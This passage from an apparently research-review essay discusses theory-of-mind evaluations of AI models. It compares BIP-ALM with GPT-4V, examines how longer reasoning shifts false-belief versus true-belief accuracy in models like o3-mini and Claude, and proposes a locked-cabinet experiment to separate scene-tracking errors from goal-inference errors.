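Jin and colleagues' test with three real people shows how much BIP-ALM depends on the planner it learned from. The test has 120 questions about 40 videos. Half the questions are about beliefs and half are about goals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with video and text.

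| System | Beliefs | Goals | Leaves a container empty-handed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 52.7 | 45.0 | 13.3 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J | 78.1 | 75.0 | 73.3 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 85.7 | 68.3 | 60.0 |

BIP-ALM did about as well here as on the main test, so it had learned more than the planner's habits. GPT-4V got only two of the 15 empty-handed questions right, so its tendency to name the object left behind isn't caused by simulated behaviour.

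This answers only part of the objection to the answer key. The researchers told the three people what to look for, so nobody browsed, changed their mind or looked for two things at once. The same method generated the questions, so the correct answers still depended on an ideal observer. A stronger test would let people pursue their own plans at home and ask them afterwards what they had wanted.

### More robust or more capable

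De Haan and colleagues argue that training models to reason at length has mostly made them more reliable at things they could already do. They altered familiar theory-of-mind puzzles to trip up models that recognise a puzzle and repeat the usual answer. Claude earned 71% of the available marks when it reasoned first and 50% when it didn't, but it completely failed the same four questions either way. If such training eventually taught models both to track scenes and to infer goals, the dispute might become irrelevant.

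In one of those four, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is in plain view, so Adu will see it when he comes back. Claude took this for a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. This error is the reverse of constraint neglect, because Claude treated Adu as ignorant of something he could see.

Other reasoning models show the same tendency. The table shows scores that de Haan and colleagues reprint for a reworded set of stories about moved objects. The person's belief is false in some stories and true in others.

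| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini began to identify false beliefs but stopped identifying true ones, and its average score stayed exactly the same. A test with only false beliefs would have made this look like a major improvement in accounting for what people don't know. For o1, more effort raised the score on true beliefs without lowering its other scores much, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

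These results only partly fit de Haan and colleagues' view. Claude's higher scores on the altered puzzles look like greater reliability, but o3-mini seems to have exchanged one bias for another. De Haan and colleagues also note that the proper comparison would be with Claude before it was trained to reason, not Claude with its reasoning switched off.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) casts more doubt on the value of long reasoning. It reports that reasoning models don't consistently beat non-reasoning models on theory-of-mind tests and that their errors are concentrated in their longest answers. Limiting the length of the reasoning raised accuracy, which suggests that some of the extra thinking does harm and that the pattern isn't only due to hard questions taking longer. Non-reasoning models, however, improved when they used chain of thought.

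### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out what the gains come from, a tester would need to hold the record constant and vary only the constraint. Suppose Karen stops at a cabinet with a glass door, looks at a bag of chips inside, and walks on. The cabinet is unlocked in one version, and in the other it is locked and she knows she has no key. The tester then asks the model how likely she is to want the chips rather than a remote control.

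If both goals are equally likely at first, and she walks away from chips she wants and could take only one time in 20, different observers would give the following answers. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Observer | Cabinet unlocked | Cabinet locked |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for the lock | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Assumes that anything she saw and left is unwanted | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Assumes that she wants what she was looking at | 0.95 | 0.95 |
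| Has lost track of the scene | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Nothing in the household tests is ever locked, so they can't distinguish the observers in the first two rows. The rule of thumb about seen objects fails here because the chips are on the list in both versions.

Each model would answer from the story alone and from a checked record, both with and without inverse planning. If tracking is the problem, the gap between the locked and unlocked versions should appear once the model has the record, and inverse planning should add little. If inference is the problem, the gap should stay small until the model also uses inverse planning. The tester should ask for probabilities, use a separate session for each version, and give the same records to people.

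A second pair of scenes should vary the effort needed to reach the chips, for instance by putting them one step away or at the far end of a long corridor. If a record of the scene is enough to account for facts but not for effort, PDDL-MIND would pass the test with the lock and fail the one with the corridor.

Ying and colleagues already have part of the data for such a test, since they collected ratings from the symbolic record with and without the inference engine for their 48 pairs of mazes. An easy first step would be to measure how far the ratings shift within each pair.
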